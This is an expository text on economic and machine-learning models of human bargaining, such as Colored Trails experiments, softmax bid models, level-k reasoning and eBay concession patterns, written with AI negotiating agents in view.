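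The multinomial probit does not require sorting options into groups, because it estimates how strongly the unobserved appeal of each option is correlated with that of every other. With 30 options, the model has 465 variances and covariances before any simplification. It is better suited to a market where the same products appear repeatedly than to Colored Trails, where each new board has different offers.

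A third remedy, the mixed logit, lets the weights vary between people. Imbens and Wooldridge illustrate the benefit with three restaurants in Berkeley: two expensive ones, with 10 and 25 per cent of customers, and a burger bar with 65 per cent. If the expensive restaurant with 25 per cent closes, softmax predicts that most of its customers will go to the burger bar, raising the bar's share to 87 per cent. In reality most would probably go to the other expensive restaurant. A model with different types of customer can predict this, because the people who chose the closed restaurant mostly belong to a type that likes expensive food.

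Gal and Pfeffer's models with two or three types are mixed logits, so they have some of this protection. If the most generous offer is no longer available, most of its probability can move to the next most generous one. But each type still follows the softmax rule, so three copies of an offer triple its odds within every type.

Bobu and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require grouping the options. They divide each option's exponential score by its total similarity to all the options, including itself, where similarity declines with the distance between features. Three identical offers then share the probability that one of them would have alone. For the routes, this rule predicted that 47.5 per cent would go left, which was not significantly different from the observed 41 per cent. But with a sample of 37, the true figure could be from about 25 to 56 per cent, so the result supports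 discounting similar options but doesn't show how large the discount should be. The rule would be easy to apply to bids, since it needs only the offers' features and a setting for how close offers must be to count as similar.

### Inferring what a chosen offer contained

In the supply-chain contest described in the first section, a program could use a bid model in reverse to infer what a winning rival had offered. Good offers win more often, so by Bayes' rule the probability of each possible set of features x, given that the offer won, is proportional to

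P(x) × P(win | x)

Suppose an offer is equally likely to have a score of 2 or 0, and the exponentials of its rivals' scores add up to 30. Its chance of winning is 7.39 / 37.39, or 20 per cent, if its score is 2, and 1 / 31, or 3 per cent, if its score is 0. If the offer wins, the probability that its score is 2 rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

The rivals' scores are usually unknown too. Gal and Pfeffer's basic method, importance sampling, draws random features for every candidate, calculates the target's chance of winning, and gives the draw that much weight. Most of the work goes into drawing rivals, so they tried three shortcuts that draw only the target each time:

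- use e^(u) as the weight, where u is the target's score, and ignore the rivals
- calculate the chance of winning against the rivals' average total, estimated once in advance
- calculate it against the smallest total found in a set of advance draws, because the target mostly wins when its rivals are weak

Ignoring the rivals causes little error when a win is unlikely. In the example, it gives a probability of 88 per cent instead of 86. But if the rivals' scores added up to only 3, ignoring them would still give 88 per cent, when the correct answer would be 74.

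A fourth method simulates the whole contest and keeps the features of whichever candidate wins. It works when the candidates are interchangeable, as offers on an unknown Colored Trails board are. Gal and Pfeffer first tested the methods on artificial candidates with one feature, allowing each the same running time, and then on the model they had learned from Colored Trails:

| Method | Relative error, 0.1% chance of winning | 1% chance | 10% chance | Absolute error, Colored Trails |
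|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw every candidate | 0.177 | 0.169 | 0.145 | 0.0232 |
| Ignore the rivals | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.241 | 0.0277 |
| Rivals' average total | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.0259 |
| Rivals' smallest total | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.0239 |
| Simulate and keep the winner | – | – | – | 0.0212 |

On Colored Trails, all three shortcuts that draw only the target did slightly worse than the method that draws every candidate, although Gal and Pfeffer conclude that such shortcuts perform much better. Their conclusion is mostly true of the artificial test, but offers on a real board are correlated, so a board with one very good deal tends to have others. A high-scoring offer therefore faces stronger competition than the shortcuts assume, and they overestimated how much the winning offer benefited the proposer.

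An agent can use the same kind of inference without calculating it explicitly. As a seller on eBay, Green and Plunkett's agent learned to reject most first offers, particularly generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay more, and many such buyers responded to the rejection by paying full price.

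## Separating preferences, beliefs and reasoning errors

Someone who offers half of ten dollars may dislike getting more than the responder. They may also expect responders to reject a smaller offer, want to avoid the risk of getting nothing, or have made a mistake. The bid models in the previous section cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose that responders accept three dollars 80 per cent of the time, four dollars 95 per cent of the time and five dollars always. The table shows how highly four proposers value each offer, allowing for the chance of a refusal:

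| Proposer | Offer 3 | Offer 4 | Offer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with correct beliefs | 5.60 | 5.70 | 5.00 |
| Dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) | 3.68 | 4.56 | 5.00 |
| Selfish, but expects acceptance rates of 50, 80 and 100 per cent | 3.50 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Selfish, but risk-averse (values x dollars at x^0.2) | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.38 |

Only the first proposer prefers to offer four dollars. If that proposer chose among the three offers by the softmax rule, with a weight of 1 per dollar, they would still offer five dollars about 21 per cent of the time.

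If the responder could not refuse, only the proposer who dislikes being ahead would still give half. If everyone learned the true acceptance rates, the pessimist would cut the offer to four dollars, but the risk-averse proposer would not. An agent that mistook either of these two for a kind person might ask them to give up points as a favour, and they would refuse.

### A bid model that includes beliefs

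To estimate preferences and beliefs separately, Ficici and Pfeffer used a version of Colored Trails in which the responder may also receive an offer from a third player, and can accept one offer or neither. The proposer sees the responder's chips but not the third player's, so must guess how strong the competition is. Players score 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each unused chip, and lose 25 for each square they fall short.

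In one example, the proposer is one square from the goal but lacks the blue chip needed to enter it, and the responder is two squares away with a blue chip they cannot use. If the proposer gives the responder a useful chip in exchange for the blue one, the proposer's score rises from 15 to 130 and the responder's from −10 to 5. The model describes this offer by two numbers, the proposer's gain g_P = 115 and the responder's gain g_R = 15.

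The proposer's own utility is

U = w_S × g_P + w_O × g_R

where a positive w_O represents generosity. The proposer also has a belief about the responder's utility, with separate weights:

V = v_S × g_R + v_O × g_P

The proposer expects the responder to accept with probability

P(accept) = e^V / (e^V + 1 + e^z)

The 1 again stands for refusing everything, and z is the utility that the proposer expects the responder to get from the outside offer. An offer with V = 1 has a 73 per cent chance of acceptance if there is no outside offer, but only 42 per cent if the outside offer is equally attractive. The proposer scores each offer by U × P(accept) and chooses among them by the softmax rule. Proposers are of several types, and each type may expect a different mix of responders.

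Generosity and fear of refusal have different effects on offers that responders are certain to accept. To see how this helps, take a single feature x, with weight w for the proposer and v for the responder. The score of an offer is then

w × x / (1 + (1 + e^z) × e^(−v × x))

When v is positive and x is very large, acceptance is nearly certain and the score approaches w × x, so the slope there gives w. Dividing the score by w × x then gives the acceptance probability the proposer assigned to every other offer. v follows from how steeply that probability rises with x, and z from how large x has to be before acceptance becomes likely. Ficici and Pfeffer use this argument to prove that no two sets of weights for one type of proposer produce the same behaviour over all possible offers.

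The proof is less useful in practice because a real board may contain no offer attractive enough to make acceptance certain, and a generous proposer and a pessimistic one can look almost the same over a narrow range of offers. Ficici and Pfeffer also acknowledge that different mixtures of types might produce identical behaviour.

### What the bids revealed about beliefs

The researchers recruited 69 people, who played up to 15 rounds with changing partners and an unrelated activity between rounds. This produced 536 proposals. They compared the models by negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood used in the previous section, so lower is better. The last column converts it to the number of offers among which a blind guesser would do as well:

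| Assumption about the proposer | Negative log likelihood | Equivalent number of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5.01 | 150 |
| Thinks responders share their own preferences | 4.50 | 90 |
| Does not think about the responder | 4.42 | 83 |
| Has correct beliefs about responders | 4.09 | 60 |
| Has possibly wrong beliefs that all proposers share | 4.08 | 59 |
| Has possibly wrong beliefs that vary by type | 4.07 | 59 |

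Including a responder improved the forecasts considerably, as long as the responder was realistic. A model in which proposers expect others to be like themselves did worse than one in which proposers have no beliefs about others. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model allowed each type of proposer to imagine only one type of responder, while the better models allowed two. But it shows that adding a theory of what people believe can make predictions worse.

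To test whether proposers' beliefs about responders were accurate, the researchers first fitted a model of responders to the responders' own choices and inserted it into the proposer model. They then let the beliefs vary to fit the proposals. The fit improved from 4.09 to 4.07, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.07, and Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that people's beliefs were slightly wrong. The evidence for this is weak, and a second test gave the opposite result. When the researchers compared the responder's gain under each model's favourite offer with the gain under the real offer, the model with correct beliefs was closer (49.0 points away against 49.6), also with a p-value of 0.07. However, they started the search for the best-fitting beliefs from the correct ones, so the search may have missed beliefs further away that fit better.

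About 67 per cent of responders cared mainly about their own gain. The other 33 per cent put a negative weight on the proposer's gain that was larger in size than the positive weight on their own, and they often preferred the outside offer. In a representative run of the model, roughly three quarters of proposers acted as if the two kinds of responder were about equally common, while the rest acted as if 97 per cent of responders cared mainly about their own gain. Averaged over all proposers, the expected share of these responders is 62 per cent, close to the actual 67 per cent. An agent that needs only a forecast for the whole population could therefore assume that proposers' beliefs are correct and lose little accuracy, but the same assumption might mislead it about a particular person.

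The model cannot test whether risk aversion explains a generous offer. Ficici and Pfeffer mention that a proposer may make such an offer to avoid uncertainty, and say they were extending the model to include this. Without a parameter for risk aversion, the model has to attribute a risk-averse proposer's caution to generosity or pessimism. Researchers could measure people's attitudes to risk separately, for example with lotteries, which involve no responder and so don't depend on beliefs about one.

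### How many steps people think ahead of a rival

Beliefs about a rival raise a further problem, because the rival also has beliefs about the player, including about what the player believes. Level-k models end this regress with a level-0 player, who chooses at random or by a simple rule. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on.

Suppose two selfish proposers each offer a responder a share of ten dollars, in whole dollars. The responder takes the higher offer and tosses a coin if the offers are equal. A level-1 proposer expects the rival to offer anything from zero to ten with equal probability, and does best by offering five. A level-2 proposer expects the rival to offer five, and so offers six.

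Cognitive hierarchy models, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, change what players expect. Each player thinks the others are a mix of all lower levels, in proportion to how common those levels are. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, and the offers below assume that it averages 1.5:

| Steps of reasoning | Offer under level-k | Offer under cognitive hierarchy |
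|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | Random |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |

The models start to differ at the third step. In the first model, a level-3 player is sure that the rival will offer six. In the second, the same player sees a 31 per cent chance of six, a 41 per cent chance of five and a 28 per cent chance of a random offer. Under these beliefs, offering six earns 2.93 dollars on average and offering seven earns 2.74. In equilibrium, both proposers would offer at least eight.

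Limited reasoning alone doesn't explain generosity in the ultimatum game. A selfish level-1 proposer who expects the responder to answer at random has no reason to offer anything, and a level-2 proposer offers the minimum.

Colored Trails allows a direct test, because two proposers competed for each responder in what appear to be the same sessions. *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) compared models of a proposer who thinks about nobody else, about the responder only, about both the responder and the rival, and about both while expecting the rival to think about them in return. On 108 new offers from the same group of people, the negative log likelihoods were 3.00, 2.84, 2.75 and 2.75, and the first two improvements were statistically significant. (These figures are lower than those above because this version merged offers with identical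 payoffs.) On 120 offers from a different group, including the rival lowered the negative log likelihood only from 2.93 to 2.91.

The merged offers are also relevant to the problem of duplicates from the previous section. The researchers added a feature for the number of exchanges that lead to the same payoffs, and models with it did much better. People seem to choose an outcome more often when there are more ways to reach it, so merging duplicates without counting them discards useful information.

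They then built agents from these models and tested them with 59 new people on 45 boards chosen to make the agents disagree. One kind of agent made the offer that a human was most likely to make, according to its model. The other kind used the same models to choose the offer with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responders' total gain |
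|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Imitates a person who ignores others | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Imitates a person who thinks about responder and rival | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best selfish agent | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The acceptance figures are fractional because the researchers averaged over identical offers. The better imitator earned more than the best selfish agent, although both reasoned in the same way about the responder and the rival. According to Ficici and Pfeffer, the responder model overestimated how often the new participants would accept aggressive offers. Such errors do more harm to an agent that maximises its expected gain than to an imitator, which mostly makes offers like those people make. The paper reports no significance tests for these scores, and the gap of 164 points is modest over 45 boards. The difference in what responders earned is much larger,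 so it is harder to attribute to chance.

### Noise in both players' choices

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that everyone makes mistakes and expects others to make them too. Players choose better options more often, with probabilities usually given by the softmax rule. In equilibrium, their beliefs are consistent with the noisy choices that follow from them (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*).

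Take the ten-dollar ultimatum game again, with two selfish players and a softmax weight of 1 per dollar:

| Offer (dollars) | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected earnings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 6.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.67 |
| 4 | 98% | 5.89 |
| 5 | 99% | 4.97 |

The best offer rises from one dollar to two because a responder is more likely to refuse one dollar by mistake. Proposers also make mistakes, so their average offer is 2.39 dollars. Mistakes can therefore make offers between two selfish people look somewhat generous.

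A selfish responder who follows the softmax rule accepts any positive offer more than half the time, however noisy their choices are, so selfishness plus noise cannot explain why most real responders refuse two dollars or less. Adding more noise doesn't help, because the responder would then refuse generous offers nearly as often as low ones.

The result changes if responders choose a rule in advance, such as "refuse anything below four dollars", instead of answering each offer separately. If proposers nearly always offer four, that rule costs the responder almost nothing, so a noisy responder may well adopt it. Low offers then become risky, and four is the proposer's best choice. *Quantal-response equilibrium models of the ultimatum bargaining game* (Yi, 2005) shows that this version of the theory has an equilibrium for any offer between zero and an equal split. This may help explain why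 bargaining habits depend on past play, but it also makes the theory of little use for predicting the first offer, because every plausible offer is consistent with it.

*Asymmetric Inequality Aversion and Noisy Behavior in Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games* (Goeree and Holt, 2000) separates noise from fairness by changing the alternating-offer game, in which a responder who refuses the first offer proposes how to divide a smaller sum. A selfish responder can claim all of that smaller sum, so the first offer should equal it. Fairness and noise both weaken this relationship, so they are hard to distinguish in ordinary experiments.

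Goeree and Holt therefore gave the players unequal fixed payments in addition to what they negotiated. In an example with ten dollars to divide, either two or eight dollars remain if the second player refuses the first offer. If both players are selfish, the first player offers two dollars in the first case and eight in the second. If the first player's fixed payment is six dollars higher than the second player's in the first case and six dollars lower in the second, equal final earnings require offers of eight and two, the reverse of the selfish pattern. Noise could bring the two selfish offers closer together, but it could not reverse their order.

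In the experiment, first offers fell as the remaining sum rose, which is strong evidence that fairness mattered. Goeree and Holt then fitted a model with inequity aversion and softmax errors. The weights on earning less and earning more than the other player were both significant, as was the amount of noise. Because the explanations predict opposite behaviour in this design, its results are more convincing than a comparison of how well several models fit the same ambiguous offers.

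### People often fail to look ahead

Softmax errors are random, but people also make systematic ones. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) studied a game in which players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, for up to three rounds. The sum was $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third.

A selfish player can solve the game by working backward from the last round. In the third round, the first player proposes again and can claim $1.25. In the second round, the other player must therefore offer at least $1.25, and keeps the remaining $1.25. The equilibrium offer in the first round is then also $1.25, while an equal split would be $2.50. People offered $2.11 on average.

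The researchers used a computer display that recorded which amounts people looked at, in what order and for how long. Participants who reason backwards need to examine the later rounds first, and most of the information search did not fit that pattern. The working-paper version by Johnson and colleagues also reports what happened when people played against robots that they knew would follow the equilibrium:

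| Opponent | Average first offer (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Another person | 2.11 |
| Robot | 1.84 |
| Robot, after instruction in backward induction | 1.22 |

Bargaining with a robot, which gives people no reason to be fair or to fear a spiteful refusal, lowered offers by 27 cents. Teaching people how to solve the game lowered them by another 62 cents. On this evidence, limited reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the usual offer and the equilibrium, and fairness and fear of a human refusal together account for the rest. The instruction may also have suggested to participants what the experimenters wanted, but the record of what participants looked at supports the same conclusion.

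The instruction also helps separate errors from preferences. Choices alone cannot show whether a systematic habit is an error or something the person wants. *Humans interpreting humans*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on AI safety), uses the example of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, to argue that telling a bias from a preference requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake. It is reasonable to base such an assumption on how behaviour changes after instruction. If people had wanted to give robots 1.84 dollars, learning to solve the game would not have led them to offer 1.22.

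Other experiments also find that people don't reason backwards as theory assumes. In *A backward induction experiment* (Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues, 2002), people played the last stage of a two-stage bargaining game differently than when it was played on its own. Concern for the other player's final payoff cannot explain this difference, since the payoffs were the same in both cases. In *Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection*, Chang, Kim and Lim (2024) ran a two-round bargaining experiment that required participants to interpret buyers' decisions in several steps, and only a few followed the equilibrium reasoning.

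People take some account of the future. *Strategic ambiguity and risk in alternating pie-sharing experiments* (Conte, Güth and Pezanis-Christou, 2023) found that first-stage decisions were related to second-stage ones, although people did not work through every hypothetical response. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) found that people can fail to reason back from later turns even when prizes are large. It studied more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, whose contestants compete in turn but do not bargain.

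An agent's best response to a generous first offer depends on why the person made it. A person who has not considered the final round may become much tougher when they reach it, and one who has learned to reason backwards from that round will offer less from the start. When trained players in Johnson and colleagues' experiment bargained with untrained ones, offers settled about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. The trained players apparently adjusted to partners who did not reason as they did.

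### What large datasets and neural networks add

Experiments with a few dozen people cannot show how well these theories work in general. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,673 people made 93,460 decisions across 2,416 games. In each game, two players simultaneously chose between two options, and a table showed what each player would earn from every combination of choices. Each participant played 20 different games without feedback, so the data describe how people behave the first time they see a game.

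The researchers trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each option, then measured other models against it. Completeness, the measure mentioned in the previous section, here takes guessing as 0 per cent and the network as 100. The errors below come from the supplement to the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, converted to percentage points:

| Model | Completeness | Typical error in the predicted share |
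|---|---|---|
| Guess 50 per cent | 0% | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 points |
| One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 points |
| Two steps, with separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% | 13 points |
| Same ingredients, adjusted to each game by neural networks | 97% | 10 points |
| Neural network alone | 100% | 9 points |

The equilibrium's completeness score of 22 per cent overstates how well it predicted people's choices. The score measures how closely its predictions correlated with what people did, but their typical error was larger than that of a constant guess. Equilibrium usually predicts that everyone will choose the same option, and people rarely do.

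The network explained 92 per cent of the variance between games, the best simple models about 79 per cent and the equilibrium 22 per cent. Little of the remaining 8 per cent may be predictable, because only about 39 people played each game and the observed share would typically differ from the true one by six or seven percentage points through chance alone.

These figures describe groups, and forecasts for individuals are much less certain. Judging by the spread of the observed shares, even perfect knowledge of every game's split would explain only about a third of the variation in individual choices. An agent facing one person also needs information about that person.

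The simple models did worse mainly because they assumed that people are equally noisy in every game. Letting a network adjust the noise to each game raised the one-step model's completeness from 82 to 91 per cent. People were more consistent when one equilibrium was best for both players, and less consistent when finding the best response took more steps or involved difficult trade-offs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 people. In games that scored higher, people took longer to decide and felt less certain, but the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

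Some of this apparent difficulty may reflect social preferences. The behavioural models assumed that players did not care about the other person's payoff, so a choice that sacrificed money for a fairer result would count as noise. In the preprint, the feature most strongly associated with noise was how much more the player could win than the opponent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unequal games may be harder to think about, but people may also have been acting on a dislike of inequality. Adding social preferences to the model could help to separate these explanations.

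It is also difficult to tell from choices alone whether a player underestimates other people or thinks only one step ahead. In the best two-step model, the fitted players responded fairly consistently but expected their opponents to be very erratic. A player who expects a nearly random opponent behaves much like a level-1 player, who thinks only one step ahead.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to bargaining. The games had two options instead of dozens, nobody could respond to an offer, and the largest bonus was 50 cents. The approach may transfer better than the fitted numbers. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) reports that BEAST-GB, a model that adds machine learning to a behavioural theory, predicted choices in unfamiliar experiments better than direct generalisation from earlier data did. An AI negotiator faces a similar problem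 whenever the board, the payoffs or the rules differ from the games in its training data, although the choices BEAST-GB predicted were not strategic.

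## Predicting offers over repeated rounds

The bid models in the last two sections predict a single offer from the available payoffs. Most bargaining also has a history, which helps predict the next offer. Within one negotiation, the earlier offers are for the same thing, so the next offer usually lies between the last two. When two people meet again to bargain over something new, their old offers no longer help predict the new ones, but how they treated each other still does.

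### Modelling concessions

The simplest models make concessions depend on time alone. If a seller starts at a price p_0, will go no lower than r and faces a deadline T, the price asked at time t is

p(t) = p_0 − (p_0 − r) × (t/T)^(1/e)

where e sets the pace. A seller who starts at 150 dollars with a limit of 90 asks for 120 dollars halfway to the deadline if e is 1, 108 if it is 2 and 148 if it is 0.2. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described rules of this kind for negotiating programs in 1998. Early offers reveal little about the limit, because a seller who has come down to 148 dollars by halfway could also be conceding steadily towards a limit of 146.

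Another approach ignores the clock and predicts each offer from the two before it. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, write the offer in round t as

p_t = γ × p_(t−1) + (1 − γ) × p_(t−2)

Here p_(t−1) is the other side's latest offer and p_(t−2) is the bargainer's own previous one. The concession weight γ is 0 for someone who does not move, 1 for someone who gives in completely and 0.5 for someone who splits the difference. Because it has no units, researchers can compare negotiations over very different things. Keniston and colleagues calculated it in seven settings:

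| Setting | Negotiations | Average γ, third offer | Fourth offer | Fifth offer | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, sold between US businesses | 21,734 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 59% |
| US insurance injury claims | 74,356 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 94% |
| Spanish television game show | 204 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 91% |
| Auto-rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 2,058 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 39% |
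| Homes in Colorado | 176 | 0.71 | – | – | 73% |
| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 8% |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 29% |

People mostly stay closer to their own last offer than to the other side's. The housing figure is an exception, partly because of how the researchers defined it. Sellers there rarely make counter-offers, so the researchers measured how far buyers move towards the list price in their second offer. In the used-car market, the buyer makes the third and fifth offers and the seller makes the fourth, so the dip to 0.18 means sellers concede less.

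The averages give a rough forecast of a whole negotiation. If an eBay seller lists an item at 150 dollars and a buyer offers 90, the next three offers would be about 125, 103 and 120. The forecast applies only to negotiations with at least three offers, because Keniston and colleagues dropped shorter sequences. They also dropped sequences in which someone made an offer outside the range of the previous two, so the model doesn't cover bargainers who take back a concession.

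### Splitting the difference

In all seven settings, many offers fall exactly halfway between the previous two. In several, bargainers also often repeat their own previous offer. A smooth concession curve would not capture either pattern. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, had already found a preference for making and accepting midpoint offers in more than 25 million eBay listings. A third of those negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest in delayed agreement or none. The researchers have released a dataset that the economists Send and Serena call uniquely rich.

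Splitting the difference between two offers doesn't necessarily divide the gain from a deal equally. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $80 and the buyer would pay up to $120. A price of $100 would give each a gain of $20. But if the seller opens at $150 and the buyer at $90, splitting the difference gives a price of $120, and the seller gets the entire $40 gain.

If a seller asks for 150, the buyer counters with 90, and each later offer is halfway between the previous two, the next offers are 120, 105 and 112.50, and they approach 110. In general, the offers approach one third of the first offer plus two thirds of the second, so the second offer has twice as much influence on the result as the first. An absurdly low counteroffer should therefore get the buyer a lower price, but sellers are less likely to split the difference after one.

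Keniston and colleagues prove that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium when neither side knows the other's limit, but so can many other patterns, and the theory gives no reason to expect this one. They suggest that the midpoint seems fair because people draw only cautious conclusions from a refusal. Suppose a buyer refuses to pay 100 dollars and offers 50. Every buyer who values the item below 100 would have refused, while one who values it more might have accepted, so from the refusal alone the seller can treat 100 as the highest value worth considering. If the seller then refuses 50, the buyer can likewise treat 50 as the lowest cost worth considering. The most they could jointly gain from a sale is then the 50 dollars between the offers, and a price of 75 splits it equally. The argument assumes that people ignore what the size of a counter-offer reveals, which seems a strong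 assumption to make about professional car dealers.

The evidence for a social norm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. People accept midpoint offers more often than offers that are slightly better for them. With opening offers of $150 and $90, a buyer would be more likely to accept $120 than $118, although $118 is cheaper. The acceptance models in earlier sections cannot reproduce this, because a weighted sum of payoffs changes steadily with the price. A selling agent with such a model might ask for $118 and get both a lower price and a lower chance of acceptance than if it had asked for $120. Adding a feature that marks the midpoint would fix this. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), adds that the other side is less likely to walk away after a midpoint offer.

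Backus and colleagues also found that concessions on eBay are gradual and reciprocal, which existing theories of bargaining do not explain. Measuring concessions in dollars can make people seem to reciprocate when they do not. In the sequence above, the seller comes down by 30 dollars, the buyer goes up by 15 and the seller comes down by another 7.50. If the opening gap had been twice as wide, every concession would have been twice as large. Across negotiations, large concessions would therefore follow large ones even if both people were applying a fixed rule and neither was rewarding the other. The concession weight avoids this problem because it measures each move relative to the gap. Even then, the two sides' concessions could be correlated because both concede more readily over some items than over others.

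### Inferring which issues matter

Many negotiations involve several issues. A landlord and a tenant may discuss the rent, the length of the lease and the furniture, and both can gain if each gives way on what matters less to them. To find such trades, a program has to infer how much weight the other side gives each issue. Research on programs that negotiate with one another has produced two common methods for doing this.

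Frequency methods assume that people give way first on what they care about least, so they count how often each issue stays the same from one bid to the next. Suppose a landlord makes four bids:

| Bid | Rent (dollars) | Lease (months) | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 24 | None |
| 2 | 1,000 | 18 | None |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12 | None |
| 4 | 1,000 | 12 | Some |

Over the three steps between bids, the rent stays the same three times, the furniture twice and the lease once. If the program starts with equal weights of one third, adds 0.1 each time an issue stays the same and then rescales the weights to add up to one, it gets 0.40 for rent, 0.33 for furniture and 0.27 for the lease. The increment is arbitrary, and so is the resulting spread of the weights, but their order depends only on the counts. Someone who keeps repeating the same bid reveals nothing about which issues matter more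 to them, since every issue gains equally.

Bayesian methods start with several hypotheses about the weights and score each by how well it explains the bids. Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov published one such method in 2008. It assumes a pace of concession, for example that a bid is worth 1 to the landlord in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Suppose one hypothesis puts a weight of 0.6 on rent and 0.2 on each other issue, and another puts 0.6 on the lease and 0.2 on each other issue. The third bid gives the landlord everything on rent and furniture and, if 12 months is the landlord's worst lease, nothing on the lease. It is worth 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second. If bids scatter around the expected value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bid is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the first hypothesis. Bayes' rule then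 raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 88 per cent.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes how quickly the landlord concedes. If the landlord was in a hurry and had planned to be down to 0.4 by the third bid, the same bid would be evidence for the second hypothesis, and the probability that rent matters most would fall to 12 per cent. The program can't distinguish a landlord who cares little about the lease from one who cares a lot but concedes quickly. This is the same difficulty as telling generosity from fear of a refusal. The problem is probably worse with people than with programs, because people often concede nothing for a while and then jump to the midpoint.

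A model can learn the pace of concessions from data on human negotiations. It estimates the probability of each offer given all the previous ones, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. Researchers can summarise the history in a few features, such as the last two offers and the time left, or let a neural network learn its own summary, as Green and Plunkett did with eBay negotiations. The network needs far more data. eBay can supply millions of sequences, but a laboratory experiment usually supplies a few hundred or a few thousand.

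### Predicting when talks will break down

A negotiator also needs to know whether there will be another offer. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, studied this with 110 people in California, who bargained in pairs over one to six dollars. Only one player in each pair knew the sum. For ten seconds, each player moved a cursor along a scale to show how much the uninformed player should get. If their positions matched for a second and a half, they had a deal. Otherwise, neither got anything. Each person played 120 rounds with changing partners.

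Theory predicts more breakdowns when the sum is small. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) If small sums led to deals as often as large ones, the informed player would always claim that the sum was small. A higher risk of breakdown after such a claim has to remove that temptation. Suppose that players always split the true sum equally and reach a deal 2/7 of the time over $1 and 3/7 of the time over $2. When the sum is $2, an honest player has a 3/7 chance of keeping $1, while a player who pretends that it is $1 has a 2/7 chance of keeping $1.50. Both are worth about 43 cents on average, so the player gains nothing by lying.

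Camerer and colleagues derived two versions of the prediction. In one, players always split the sum equally. In the other, they avoid unnecessary breakdowns, and the uninformed player never gets more than two dollars.

| Sum (dollars) | Deals if players always split equally | Deals if players put efficiency first | Observed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| 2 | 43% | 60% | 48% |
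| 3 | 57% | 80% | 54% |
| 4 | 71% | 100% | 69% |
| 5 | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Both versions predict the direction correctly, but the equal-split version is off by 9 percentage points on average and the efficient version by about 20. Neither explains why a fifth of the negotiations over six dollars failed. The payoffs fit the efficient version better, though. When the sum was five or six dollars, 31 per cent of deals gave the uninformed player two dollars, and 19 per cent were equal splits.

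The researchers then tried to predict breakdowns from the players' behavior. They recorded 34 features of the bargaining, such as the gap between the two positions and the time since anyone had moved. They trained a logistic regression on seven of the eight sessions, using a penalty that drops uninformative features, and tested it on the remaining session. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk of breakdown to a randomly chosen negotiation that broke down than to a randomly chosen one that ended in a deal. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

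From about two seconds into the game, the features predicted breakdowns as well as the sum did, and the two together predicted them better. This is useful because an outside observer and one of the players normally do not know the sum. However, the values Camerer and colleagues plot all lie between 0.50 and 0.75, so the forecasts were far from reliable.

The best predictors were the informed player's current offer and the gap between the players' positions. Opening positions still mattered near the deadline. A generous late offer was more strongly associated with a deal if the player making it had started low, perhaps because the offer looked better by comparison. Deals were also more likely when players chose an amount that was half of one of the possible sums, unless each player had settled on a different such amount.

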